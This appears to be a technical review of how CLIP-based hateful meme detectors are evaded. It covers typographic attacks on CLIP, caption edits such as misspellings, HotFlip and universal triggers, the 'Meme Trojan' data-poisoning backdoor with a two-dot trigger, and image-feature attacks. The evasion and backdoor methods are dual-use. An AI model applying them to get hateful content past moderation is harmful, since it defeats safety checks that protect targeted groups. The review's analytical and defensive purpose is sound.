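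The captions were still on the images, so the small drop fits the idea that the encoder reads them. But these memes are also fairly easy to classify from either input alone. In Burbi and colleagues' tests on COVID-19 memes, CLIP's text embedding had an AUROC of 87.00, its image embedding 91.59, and their sum 91.62. MOMENTA's collapse may be more informative. MOMENTA also uses CLIP's image embedding, so its later layers apparently depended on the caption string. Even if the image embedding contains the caption's message, a detector may not have learned to use it.

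### When the written word overrides the picture

In a typographic attack, someone adds a word to an image and the model classifies the image by the word. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows a cat with "Goose" written over it, which CLIP labels a goose. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the text embedding of each candidate label. The written word moves the image embedding towards the text embedding of "goose", and if it moves far enough, CLIP chooses the wrong label.

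Such attacks show the effect of written words more directly than the hateful meme probe does, because the rest of the image stays the same. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) printed the name of a wrong category at a random place on photographs from 100 object categories. They tested OpenCLIP models, which have CLIP's design but different training data. The accuracy of one model, ViT-L, fell from 79.8% to 51.9%.

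They then looked for where in the encoder this happens. The encoder cuts an image into square patches and keeps a vector for each. It also keeps one extra vector, the class token, from which it computes the image embedding. In every layer, components called attention heads copy information from the patches into the class token, and each head gives every patch a weight that determines how much it copies from that patch.

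Hufe and colleagues trained two linear probes on the class token after each layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the printed word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually across the layers. Accuracy on the word stayed low through the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and passed 99% at the last layer in every model. A linear probe can therefore almost always identify from the final vector which of 100 names is printed on the photograph, although choosing among 100 names is much easier than recovering a sentence.

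To find the heads responsible, they printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a score

$$T = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} a_t(x)}{\sum_t a_t(x)}$$

where $a_t(x)$ is the weight that the head gives to patch *t* of photograph *x*. The fraction is the share of the head's attention to the image that goes to the text. A few heads scored far above the rest, all of them in the second half of the encoder.

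The researchers switched heads off one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring head. They left a head off if this improved accuracy on the mislabelled photographs, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by one percentage point. This removed 29 of the 288 heads in ViT-L and 8 of the 144 in the smallest model. They also tried a much simpler defence, finding the text with an OCR program and blurring it.

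| ViT-L model | Ordinary photographs | Photographs with a wrong word | Word recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 79.8% | 51.9% | 65.8% |
| 29 heads switched off | 79.5% | 72.2% | 35.5% |
| Text blurred | 79.5% | 75.1% | – |

The last column gives scores on a test in which the model picks the right word for a cropped image from a short list. Across all the models and two list lengths, switching the heads off lowered the score by 8 to 30 points. The encoder therefore relies heavily on these heads to read, though the remaining 35.5% suggests that it doesn't rely on them alone.

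Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. They trained small networks to split each head's output into features, then looked at which images activated each feature. In some heads, a feature responded to images that looked alike, such as pictures of ducks, while in others the images had only printed text in common. Suppressing the text heads raised average accuracy across five models from 45.6% to 82.4% on a set of photographs with misleading sticky notes. Dyslexify reached 63.7% on the same set. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by one point.

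Both studies used OpenCLIP models, while most of the meme detectors use OpenAI's original CLIP. The original may recognize written words better, since Radford and colleagues report 90.0% on the same word-recognition benchmark, though perhaps with a different list of words. The exact heads and percentages probably don't apply to the meme detectors, but written words very likely have a strong effect on the original's embedding too.

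### Noise in one task, evidence in the other

A cat with "Goose" written on it is still a cat. In object recognition, the right answer depends only on the picture, so ignoring the word protects an encoder from misleading text without making it less accurate. For the skunk meme, the right answer also depends on the caption. An encoder that ignored "Love the way you smell today" would be hard to mislead with text, but it couldn't detect the insult.

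Defences against typographic attacks don't transfer to hateful memes, although the failures look alike, because an object classifier should give the same answer whatever the text, while a meme detector must still tell a hateful caption from a benign confounder's. Switching off the text heads makes the image embedding less sensitive to respelled captions, but also to the new captions that make a meme harmless.

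Hufe and colleagues list content moderation among the safety-critical uses of CLIP, and they offer their modified models as replacements for such uses. But they warn that these models are unsuitable where reading text is useful, as it clearly is in hateful meme detection. Liu and colleagues have a gentler version that suppresses a text head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free images. That would help little with memes, because nearly all of them contain text.

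A detector that also takes the caption as text input could still get the caption from there if its image encoder stopped reading it. Some meme systems are deliberately built this way.

### Erasing the caption first

According to *The Hateful Memes Challenge Next Move*, Zhu, who won the 2020 competition, used OCR to find the text in each meme and removed it so that the image part of his system received a clean picture. His system combined several vision-and-language models older than CLIP. In *Disentangling Hate in Online Memes*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2021) extracted the caption with EasyOCR and then erased it with image-editing software, because the lettering interfered with identifying the people and things in the picture, including the apparent race and gender of any faces. Their text encoder was BERT.

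Among systems that use CLIP, Mr.Harm, from *Beneath the Surface* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2023), comes closest to hiding the caption from CLIP's image encoder. It paints over the caption to separate the text from the picture and takes its image features from a frozen CLIP encoder, but it is less clear whether those features come from the painted-over picture or the original meme. Hate-CLIPper and ISSUES pass the meme to CLIP's image encoder with the caption still on it, and Pramanick and colleagues describe no erasing step in MOMENTA.

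Erasing closes the pixel path to the caption and leaves it open to the picture. This has a real advantage, because the image embedding then describes the skunk without any influence from the lettering, and the fusion step gets one input about the picture and one about the words. The disadvantage is that the detector has only one copy of the caption. What remains depends on the OCR program, assuming that the same program finds the text for erasing and supplies the string:

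| | OCR reads the caption correctly | OCR finds the caption but misreads it | OCR doesn't find the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption left on the picture | string and pixels | pixels only | pixels only |
| Caption erased first | string only | neither | pixels only |

The middle column matters most because OCR programs misread real memes so often. If a system misreads a caption and then erases it from the image, neither the text input nor the image contains the original words. This loss doesn't show up in benchmarks that supply transcriptions, because the text input stays correct after the caption is erased.

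## Which caption edits can cause a miss, and where in the detector does each act?

Some caption edits stop the OCR program from reading the letters. Others survive OCR but break familiar words into fragments, so the text encoder receives input that was rare in its training data. Added words leave the original caption intact but shift its embedding. A paraphrase or code word goes through every stage correctly, but the detector doesn't treat the new wording as hateful. The table assumes that someone draws the edited caption on the picture, as a person posting a meme must.

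| Edit | What OCR returns | What happens to the caption embedding | What the pixel path carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur or noise over the letters | wrong or missing words | it represents the wrong sentence | damaged lettering, perhaps still readable |
| Misspelled or split words | the misspelling | it depends on unfamiliar fragments | the misspelling |
| Added words | the original plus the additions | it shifts towards the additions | the original, plus the additions if they are large enough |
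| Paraphrase or code words | the new wording | it represents the new wording | the new wording |

When researchers edit only the supplied string, the pixel path carries the original message whatever the edit.

### Blur and noise

Aggarwal and colleagues chose two of their edits to damage OCR. One blurred the caption, and the other used EasyOCR to locate the caption and scattered black and white pixels over that area alone. If OCR then returns "Love the way smell today", the text encoder receives only ordinary words, with no sign that "you" is missing. If OCR returns nothing, the encoder receives an empty string, so all such memes get the same caption embedding.

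An edit that defeats OCR may not defeat the pixel path. Shrinking the picture to 224 by 224 pixels averages neighbouring pixels, so light blur or fine speckle that confuses OCR at full size may largely disappear. But small lettering may disappear too, and heavy blur survives.

### Misspelled words

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested misspellings on seven text-only hate detectors. Five used whole words from a fixed vocabulary and replaced anything else with a single "unknown" token, so a misspelled insult and a misspelled compliment became the same token. Replacing letters with digits cut these detectors' F1 for the hate class from 0.43–0.76 to 0–0.19. The other two used short runs of characters, many of which survive a misspelling, and their F1 fell only from 0.75 to about 0.6.

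CLIP's text encoder splits an unfamiliar word into fragments in its vocabulary, so it doesn't need an unknown token. "Smlel" might become "sm" and "lel". The fragments keep some information, but they can also mislead the model. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) shows this in a model that builds each word's embedding from its characters. Changing "local" to "loral" made "moral" and "coral" the closest words, and "local" was not among the five nearest.

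Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on CLIP itself in *Robustness in Both Domains*. CLIP's text encoder sorted news articles into four topics with 74.4% accuracy, which fell to 44.7% after they made the most damaging single-character change they could find in each article. In a separate test, CLIP had to find the right picture for each of 1,000 written queries. It ranked the right picture first for 49.1% of the queries, but for 37.3% after one changed character and 30.7% after two, even though the edits could not create a new English word. Both tests used the worst edits that a search could find, so an accidental typo would usually do less harm.

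Some attacks on typed posts have no equivalent on a meme. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists an attack that used invisible characters and look-alike letters from other alphabets to cut a text-only hate detector's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. Invisible characters don't appear in an image, and OCR will probably read a look-alike as the letter it resembles, so these edits matter only if someone directly changes the string passed to CLIP. Changing capitals to small letters doesn't affect the text path either, because CLIP lower-cases the string.

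### HotFlip: finding the worst character

HotFlip is a way to find damaging changes without trying each one. It needs full access to the classifier. Let *J* be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. For replacing character *a* with character *b* at a given position, the estimated change in loss is

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_a}$$

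where $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the inputs that switch each character on or off at that position. One run of the classifier forwards and one backwards gives the estimates for every possible replacement, and a search then combines several good ones. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a sentence about the township of Soweto moved a news classifier from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%.

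Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether people could still understand the edited texts. Participants' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. But their task was to name the topic of a news item, which many words reveal, whereas an insult may depend on one word.

HotFlip's character version does not apply directly to CLIP, because changing one letter can replace one token with two or three, and that change has no derivative. An attacker can instead find edits by trial, as Evtimov and colleagues did on older detectors. They generated small random changes, discarded any that made the string too different from the original, and kept the ones that most reduced the detector's confidence in the right answer.

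Meme research also uses the name HotFlip more loosely. In *Rainbow Noise*, Tong, Wei and colleagues (2025) edited the captions of memes about LGBTQ people with four methods, one of which they call HotFlip and describe as a small number of character edits. In their example, "freedom" becomes "c4wwsPn", "fight" becomes "scrap", and the phrase "universal gas constant" is added. A few character flips would not produce these changes. Much of the edited sentence is unreadable, so the edit does not preserve the meaning.

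### Added words: "love" and universal triggers

Adding hateful words to an ordinary message makes it hateful, but a hateful message may stay just as hateful when ordinary words are added. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that added words should therefore work against a classifier that weighs signs of hate against signs of harmlessness, because it treats the two cases alike. When they appended 10 to 50 common English words to each hateful text, the F1 of the two character-based detectors fell from 0.75 to about 0.5.

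Their best-known attack removes the spaces from a message and adds the word "love". It reduced all five word-based detectors to an F1 of 0.01 or less, but removing the spaces alone did the same, because it turned the whole message into one unknown token. They added "love" in case a detector treated that token as hateful. For the character-based detectors, the word lowered the score by only one or two further points, so the paper's title suggests a larger effect than its results show. The combination also reduced the "toxicity" scores from Google's Perspective service for nine rude sentences from at least 0.88 to at most 0.37.

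Aggarwal and colleagues moved the idea to memes by drawing "LOVE" at a random place in the picture, in a font five pixels high. They repeated the test with "CARESS" to see whether the effect was specific to one word. Lettering this small probably acts through the text path or not at all. In a picture 800 pixels high, five pixels shrink to about 1.4 when the detector resizes it, which leaves nothing for the image encoder to read. The word enters the string only if OCR finds it. (The skunk's caption already starts with "love", so it offers little room for this particular edit.)

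A universal trigger is a short string that pushes a classifier towards a chosen answer on almost any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for the trigger *t* that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\big]$$

which is the average loss for the wrong answer $\tilde{y}$ when *t* stands in front of each text *x*. The search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and replaces one word after another, using the same kind of estimate as HotFlip. For film reviews it arrived at "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

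Triggers can also transfer to models not used in the search. In a task that tests whether one sentence follows from another, adding the irrelevant word "championship" to the front reduced one such model's accuracy from 90.88% to 0.77% on cases where the sentence does follow. Tong and colleagues write that HotFlip and universal triggers transfer to CLIP-based models, but the papers on both methods predate CLIP and can't support that claim.

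A trigger adds words without replacing any, so the original caption stays intact in both paths, but the added words are conspicuous nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can catch such strings and looks for triggers that sound natural.

### Paraphrases and code words

The paraphrase "I love how you smell today" is as insulting over a skunk as the original caption. OCR reads it correctly, its tokens are common words, and its embedding should stay close to the original's if the encoder captures the meaning. Back-translation produces such paraphrases automatically by translating a caption into another language and back. In Tong and colleagues' example, "the freedom of any individual" becomes "the freedom of everyone". Back-translation doesn't search for wording that fools the detector, so it is a better test of the detector's consistency than of what a determined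 person could do.

A deliberate paraphrase can be much further from the original. Chai and colleagues cite a text-only detector that flagged "I want to kill you" as hate but not "I would love to send you to heaven today". They collect success rates for rewording by language models that range from 15.7% on a misinformation detector to 90.7% on a hate detector, which is too wide a range to suggest a typical figure.

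Changing words without changing the meaning is also harder than changing letters without doing so. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a study in which 56.5% of word-replacement attacks changed the sentence's meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues imposed strict rules against this, they fooled a film-review classifier with one or two replaced words in only 41 cases, 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. An example in Chai and colleagues replaces a sexist insult with "knuckleheads". The detector then outputs "non-hate", which may well be correct under the usual definition of hate speech because the edit removed the sexism.

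Code words keep the caption's meaning only for readers who know the code. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes how political activists in China replaced censored words with others that sound the same to get past keyword matching on the social network Weibo. A CLIP-based detector doesn't need an exact keyword, but its text encoder tends to give a code word its ordinary meaning. The pixel path doesn't help, because the picture shows the same code word.

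### From the embedding to the verdict

In the toy version of align-fusion, with weights −1 and 3 and the image embedding at (0.8, 0.6), a caption embedding (*a*, *b*) gives the weighted sum

$$z = -0.8a + 1.8b - 0.5$$

An edit that moves the caption from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) lowers *z* by 0.16 through *a* and by 0.36 through *b*. An edit that turned the embedding by the same angle in the other direction would have the opposite effect:

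| Caption embedding | Fused vector | Image–text similarity | Hate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (0.6, 0.8) | (0.48, 0.48) | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Evading edit: (0.8, 0.6) | (0.64, 0.36) | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Opposite edit: (0.35, 0.94) | (0.28, 0.56) | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The similarity between caption and image can move in the opposite direction from the hate score, so an operator can't safely assume that a caption that fits its image is harmless, or rely on a poor match to reveal tampering.

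The image encoder can sometimes prevent a miss. Suppose it had also picked up the original caption, placing the image embedding at (0.6, 0.8). The score would then be 0.74 before the edit and 0.61 after it, still above the threshold of 0.5. But if someone redraws the caption, the image embedding can shift too, and the detector may then miss the meme.

### What an attacker may know

Evtimov and colleagues distinguish five attackers. The strongest has the full model and can search for edits against the detector itself, so this attack shows the worst that an operator might face. The second has only the training data and can train a similar detector, search for edits against it, and hope that they also work on the original. The third has the public component that extracts the image features. The last two have no part of the detector. One is a machine-learning expert who can use other public models,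 and the other has no expertise and can only make changes blindly.

Most CLIP-based detectors use CLIP's public encoders unchanged, so anyone can measure how far an edit moves the caption's embedding. But outsiders don't have the small trained part, which determines whether the move lowers or raises the hate score. In the toy example, the evading edit and its opposite move the caption equally far. A person who trains a similar classifier on a public dataset such as the Hateful Memes data can make an informed guess about whether the score will fall or rise.

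Searching for a universal trigger requires a model, but anyone can copy the result, so an attacker can do harm with less knowledge of the detector. Real users also have slightly more access than Evtimov and colleagues' no-access attackers, who cannot query the detector at all, because a user whose post disappears can reword it and try again.

### Backdoors planted in training

An evading edit exploits a weakness that the detector already has. In a backdoor attack, someone creates the weakness by tampering with the training data so that the detector learns to classify memes containing a particular mark, the trigger, as harmless. The detector can seem to work normally without the trigger, so testing it on ordinary memes may not reveal the problem.

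Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Meme Trojan*, demonstrated a backdoor attack on hateful meme detectors. Their attacker cannot control how the operator trains the detector but can alter 1% of the training memes, which is 85 of the 8,500 in the Hateful Memes data. The trigger is a pair of small dots at the end of the caption. Because the dots are drawn on the picture, they reach the image side directly, and OCR can pass them to the text side as punctuation. Ordinary full stops might activate the backdoor by accident, so they blended in a faint pattern that real punctuation lacks.

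They tested six detectors. Only one of them, Mr.Harm, takes its image features from CLIP. These are the shares of its trials in which the attack succeeded:

| Dataset | Text typed in by hand | Text read by OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 93% | 83% |
| Misogynous memes (MAMI) | 97% | 55% |
| COVID-19 memes (HarMeme) | 83% | 56% |

The attack is weaker with OCR, which often fails to recognise the dots. In another test on the Hateful Memes data, a trigger in the text alone succeeded against Mr.Harm 96% of the time and one in the image alone 66%, though the two triggers had different designs. The dots work only because the detector learned from the altered memes, so these results don't show that adding two dots to a caption would fool an ordinary detector.

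### Evidence from real platforms

People try to evade moderation in these ways. Meta's *The challenge of detecting hate speech* lists misspelling words, avoiding certain phrases and modifying images among the ways people change hateful posts to avoid detection. This is direct evidence from a company that runs such systems, but includes no figures for how often people do this or how often it works. Columbia Engineering's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook's Meme-Reading AI* reports attempts by followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory and compares these followers to file-sharing users who wrote "Britney Speers" to avoid record companies' lawyers.

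The best-documented successful evasions involve misinformation. Avaaz, an activist organisation, examined Facebook posts from before the 2020 US election that repeated claims fact-checkers had already rejected, and found that 42% carried no warning label. Changing the background, cropping the picture or slightly altering the post was often enough to avoid a label. According to MPR News' *Tiny changes let false claims about COVID-19, voting evade Facebook fact checks* (2020), Facebook labelled a meme claiming that mail-in ballots need two stamps, but not versions with a different font or background colour, or with the text typed out. People shared one unlabelled version 20,000 times. CNN (2020) independently confirmed several of Avaaz's examples.

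These cases are weak evidence about hate classifiers because Facebook's system was doing a different task. Columbia Journalism Review, which found 23 instances of one misleading meme, attributes the failure to similarity matching, in which software checks whether a new post is a copy of one that reviewers have already judged. A new font can defeat a matcher by making the copy look different. A hate classifier classifies each meme independently, and if OCR reads the new font correctly, its text path receives the same string as before. The 42% figure also doesn't show how many people meant to evade detection, since users crop and restyle memes for many reasons. None of these reports documents a caption edit that got a hateful meme past a CLIP-based classifier on a live platform.

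## What happened when researchers edited the captions?

Most of the measurements come from three studies, and only the latest of them tested a detector built on CLIP. Evtimov and colleagues used the original baselines for the Hateful Memes data. Aggarwal and colleagues published in 2023 but also chose detectors with older encoders, so both studies are now mainly history. Tong and colleagues tested MemeCLIP in 2025. The studies also differ in which copy of the caption they edited:

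| Study | Caption string | Lettering on the picture | Detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evtimov and colleagues | edited directly | original | six from before CLIP |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | new OCR of the altered picture | altered | three from before CLIP |
| Tong and colleagues | edited directly | original wording | MemeCLIP and MemeBLIP2 |

### Random and guided edits

Evtimov and colleagues' six detectors correctly classified only 60 to 70% of the unedited test memes. The researchers then edited the captions by inserting emojis, swapping characters, adding typos and splitting words. They made some edits at random and found others by trial and error, looking for changes that made the detectors perform worse.

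| Edit to the string | What guided it | Correct verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Light | nothing (random) | 9–15% |
| Light | a similar detector trained on the same data | 16–19% |
| Light | the detector itself | 25–30% |
| Heavy | nothing (random) | 25–30% |

The light edits were limited to an edit distance of 0.07, which, if it is a share of the caption's length, allows about two changed characters in "Love the way you smell today". The random and guided versions had the same limit, so the rise from 9–15% with random edits to 25–30% with guided ones comes from knowing which characters to change. The guided light edits did as much damage as the heavy edits, which made captions unreadable. The heavy edits therefore don't count as evasion, but they show roughly what these detectors lost when they received no usable text.

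A detector with a flip rate of about 30% could be missing every hateful meme. Suppose it correctly classifies 45 of 50 harmless memes and 20 of 50 hateful ones, an accuracy of 65%. If it labels every meme with a gibberish caption "harmless", it still gets those 45 harmless memes right but misses the 20 hateful ones it had caught before. The flip rate is then 20 of 65, or 31%. Evtimov and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately, so their figures fit both this case and much milder ones.

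The pictures kept their original lettering throughout. This probably helped these detectors very little, because image encoders before CLIP were poor at reading text. The same test would be much easier for a CLIP-based detector, because its image encoder could still read the original words.

### Were image attacks stronger?

Evtimov and colleagues also attacked the images while leaving the captions unchanged. Their method repeatedly adjusts every pixel, within a fixed limit, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. An attacker who had only the training data, and built the attack against their own classifier, flipped 44% of correct verdicts. When the attacker had access to the actual classifier, the rate was 98% for classifiers that train their own image network and 24% for those that use an off-the-shelf object detector. The researchers treat the 24% as a lower bound because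 their attack was simple.

Another attack used the benign confounders. For a hateful meme such as the skunk, the attacker alters the photograph until the object detector's internal features resemble those it produces for the roses. In symbols, the attacker looks for a small change to the picture *x* that reduces

$$\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert_2$$

where *y* is the confounder's picture and *f* gives the object detector's features. People still see a skunk, but the later layers receive something closer to roses. This flipped 45% of the correct verdicts on the 483 test memes that had a counterpart with the same caption and the opposite label, and it required no access to the hate detector at all. The researchers conclude that ready-made components put a detector at risk. The warning probably applies to CLIP's public image encoder too.

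Evtimov and colleagues conclude from these results that image attacks were stronger than text attacks. The comparison is uneven, because the image attack could adjust thousands of pixels and the text attack only a few characters. The ranking also reverses for attackers with no technical skill: random noise on the picture flipped 5 to 8% of correct classifications, while light random edits to the caption flipped 9 to 15%. Someone who simply wants to post a meme is more like this unskilled attacker.

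Combining the two kinds of attack worked best. With access only to the training data, an attacker flipped 73% of Concat BERT's correct verdicts and 67% of MMBT-Grid's. If a 44% image attack and an 18% text attack worked independently, they would together flip

$$1 - (1 - 0.44)(1 - 0.18) = 0.54$$

or 54%. The higher figures suggest that the two attacks reinforced each other, although 44% is an average and these two detectors may have been weaker than average to begin with.

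The type of fusion made little difference when the attacker altered only one input. The two detectors hurt most by the combined attacks fuse text and image at different stages, but both train their own image network, which may matter more than the stage of fusion. None of the six detectors multiplies image and text embeddings as Hate-CLIPper and MemeCLIP do, so the results don't show whether that kind of fusion is easier or harder to evade.

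### Altering the picture and running OCR again

Aggarwal and colleagues altered the images in three test sets, ran Google's OCR service on them and gave the detectors whatever text it returned. Two of the detectors, VisualBERT and UNITER, process words and image regions together in one network. The third concatenates features from the language model RoBERTa and the image network ResNet.

The table gives the loss in macro-F1 in points, as a range across the three detectors. A minus sign means that the score rose.

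| Alteration | Hateful Memes | Misogynous memes (MAMI) | COVID-19 memes (HarMeme) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny "LOVE" added | −0.6 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −2.9 to −0.2 |
| Caption blurred | −1.4 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 5.1 to 10.0 |
| Speckle on the caption | −1.6 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 1.2 | −2.8 to 3.9 |
| Heavy speckle everywhere | 2.0 to 3.9 | 4.4 to 5.5 | 8.3 to 16.6 |
| Newsprint effect everywhere | 0.5 to 3.8 | 6.8 to 14.5 | 4.6 to 7.9 |
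| Strong pixel swapping everywhere | 2.7 to 6.7 | 4.2 to 8.8 | 25.4 to 28.2 |

(Aggarwal and colleagues call these percentage differences, but their figures are consistent from table to table only if they are points.)

The loss of about 10% that the paper highlights for a text attack comes from blurring captions in the HarMeme data, which has only 354 test memes. On the other two datasets, blurring lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. Aggarwal and colleagues don't report how many words the OCR service misread after each alteration, so these small drops have at least two possible explanations. The service may have read the blurred captions correctly, or its errors may have changed few of the detectors' verdicts. Scores on the Hateful Memes data also had little room to fall, since they started at only 61 to 64.

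The "LOVE" result probably reflects the OCR more than the detectors. When Aggarwal and colleagues replaced the word with "CARESS", they got the same results, although different words should produce different embeddings and change at least a few verdicts. The OCR service probably never read the lettering, which was five pixels high, so neither word reached the text encoder, but this is only an inference. If so, the experiment did not test whether an added friendly word misleads a meme detector.

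Adding the tiny word also shows how much scores can move for no good reason. On the HarMeme data, it raised one detector's score by 2.9 points, which may have happened because saving the pictures again or running OCR a second time changed some strings. Other changes of about three points on this dataset therefore mean little, and most of the changes from speckle on the caption are no larger than that. Blur lowered all three detectors' scores by more, so those losses are more likely to be real.

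One result fits this explanation less well. On the misogynous memes, the concatenation detector lost 16.5 points when the pictures had both speckle and "LOVE", but only 5 to 6 points with speckle alone. If the word never reached the detector, adding it shouldn't have made such a difference. Aggarwal and colleagues don't explain the larger loss, and neither of the other two detectors lost nearly as much.

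The researchers conclude that image attacks were always more severe than text attacks. But speckle, newsprint dots and swapped pixels across the whole picture also damage the caption, and the researchers ran OCR on the damaged version. The loss of up to 28 points therefore combines the effects of image distortion and errors in the extracted text, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. Giving the detector the distorted picture with the original caption text would have separated the two effects.

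Under the strongest distortion, the detectors scored 47 to 51 macro-F1 on the HarMeme data. A coin toss would score about 47 on a dataset where a quarter of the memes are hateful, so the detectors had become almost useless. Macro-F1 doesn't distinguish missed hateful memes from false alarms.

### MemeCLIP with edited captions

Tong and colleagues used PrideMM, the dataset that Shah and colleagues published with MemeCLIP. They applied four kinds of caption edit and three kinds of image noise, separately and in all twelve combinations. For comparison, they also tested MemeBLIP2, a detector that Liu, Tong and colleagues (2025) built on a different pair of encoders, those of BLIP-2.

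The image noise consisted of a faint pattern designed to mislead image classifiers, a set of common corruptions such as blur, and AugMix, which blends several mild distortions of the same picture. These are MemeCLIP's accuracies for three of the caption edits:

| Caption string | Picture unchanged | Misleading pattern | Common corruptions | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.743 | – | – | – |
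| Typos | 0.721 | 0.730 | 0.712 | 0.728 |
| "HotFlip" | 0.708 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.708 |
| Back-translation | 0.743 | 0.698 | 0.664 | 0.689 |

When researchers edited only the caption, the most damaging edit, HotFlip, lowered the classifier's score by 3.5 points. HotFlip can make a caption unreadable, so typos are a better test of evasion. They lowered the score by 2.2 points, or about 11 memes in 500 if the test set is a tenth of PrideMM, as in Shah and colleagues' split.

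Such small losses may suggest that MemeCLIP is hard to evade, but the design gave it a great deal of help. Tong and colleagues write that the images "remain clean" during the caption edits, which means that they did not redraw the captions. MemeCLIP received a misspelled string together with a picture on which the same sentence was still spelled correctly, and CLIP's image encoder can read printed words. Nobody posting a meme can arrange this. (Tong and colleagues promise to release their code but give no address for it, so the paper's own description is the best evidence about the pictures.)

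Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested CLIP on image searches, where the written query was its only source of the words. Changing one or two characters did far more damage there than Tong and colleagues' typos did in memes. But those changes were the most damaging ones the researchers could find, while Tong and colleagues' typos were not aimed at a particular detector, so the intact lettering in the meme images explains only part of the difference.

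MemeCLIP's loss of 2 to 4 points and the 9 to 15% flip rate in Evtimov and colleagues' study may describe equally fragile detectors, so comparing them doesn't show that CLIP has made detectors sturdier. If a detector gets 65 of 100 memes right and an edit flips 12% of those verdicts, it loses about 8 correct verdicts. But random edits can also correct some of the 35 wrong ones. If they correct 5, accuracy falls by only 3 points.

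### Some results don't fit together

Back-translation alone did not reduce MemeCLIP's performance, but combined with image noise it lowered performance by 4.5 to 8.0 points, the most of any edit. Typos were harmful alone, but in the same combinations they lowered performance by only 1.4 to 3.2 points. Added trigger phrases lowered it by 0.6 to 2.6 points.

Perhaps the detector relied on the picture's lettering to compensate for the paraphrase, and the noise damaged that lettering. But typos and HotFlip should have made the detector rely on the lettering even more, and two of the three kinds of noise raised its accuracy on memes with typos. Tong and colleagues offer no explanation, and a mistake in the combined back-translation tests seems about as likely as a real effect.

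Under common corruptions, MemeCLIP ranked hateful memes above harmless ones about equally well with back-translated captions (AUROC 0.804) and HotFlip captions (0.805), but its accuracy was lower with back-translated captions (0.664 versus 0.706). The extra loss must therefore come from where the scores lay relative to the threshold, and an operator who noticed the shift could recover much of the lost accuracy by moving the threshold.

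The scores on unedited memes also vary. Tong and colleagues give MemeBLIP2's accuracy as 75.7% in one place and 76.8% in another, a 1.1-point gap that is half the size of the effect of typos on MemeCLIP. MemeBLIP2's own paper reports 77.5%. For MemeCLIP, Tong and colleagues report 74.3%, while Shah and colleagues measured 76.06% on a different split of the data.

Averaged over the twelve combinations, MemeCLIP lost 2.9 points of accuracy and MemeBLIP2 lost 3.7. That difference is smaller than the gap between MemeBLIP2's baselines, which weakens the claim that MemeCLIP is more robust. Which model lost less also depends on the edit. In the combinations with back-translation, MemeCLIP lost about 6 points on average and MemeBLIP2 only 2.

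A separate measure in the paper, "absolute robustness", makes every detector look almost unaffected. Its formula divides the loss in accuracy by 100, which is correct for accuracies from 0 to 100, but Tong and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1. In one test, accuracy fell by 0.075, to close to chance, yet the robustness is given as 0.999 instead of the correct 0.925.

### Did more hateful memes get through?

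Tong and colleagues don't report miss rates either, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They describe their F1 scores as averages over both classes. Several of these scores are higher than the accuracy in the same row, however, which is impossible for a two-class average. To see why, let *E* be the share of memes that the detector gets wrong. Each class's F1 equals

$$1 - \frac{E}{D}$$

where *D* is twice the share of memes correctly put in that class, plus *E*. The two values of *D* always add up to 2. The average of the two F1 scores is therefore highest when both are 1, and it then equals 1 − *E*, which is the accuracy.

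The most natural alternative is that the figures are F1 scores for the hateful class alone. In that case the share of memes that are hateful and caught is

$$TP = \frac{F_1 \times E}{2(1 - F_1)}$$

On unedited memes, MemeCLIP has an F1 of 0.727 and misclassifies 25.6% of images, which implies that it correctly flags 34.1% of all images as hateful. About 49% of PrideMM's images are hateful, so MemeCLIP catches about 70% of the hateful ones (0.341/0.49) and misses about 30%. Its other errors are false alarms.

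| Detector and condition | Accuracy | F1 | Estimated miss rate | Estimated false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemeCLIP, unedited | 0.744 | 0.727 | 30% | 21% |
| MemeCLIP, back-translation and corruptions | 0.664 | 0.659 | 34% | 33% |
| MemeCLIP, HotFlip and AugMix | 0.708 | 0.683 | 36% | 23% |
| MemeBLIP2, unedited | 0.757 | 0.755 | 24% | 25% |
| MemeBLIP2, typos and misleading pattern | 0.680 | 0.702 | 23% | 41% |
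| MemeBLIP2, HotFlip and AugMix | 0.710 | 0.674 | 39% | 20% |

These estimates assume that the guess about F1 is right and that the test set has the usual share of hateful memes. If they are roughly right, MemeCLIP's lowest accuracy came mostly from a rise in false alarms, and it missed slightly more hateful memes in a condition where its accuracy fell much less.

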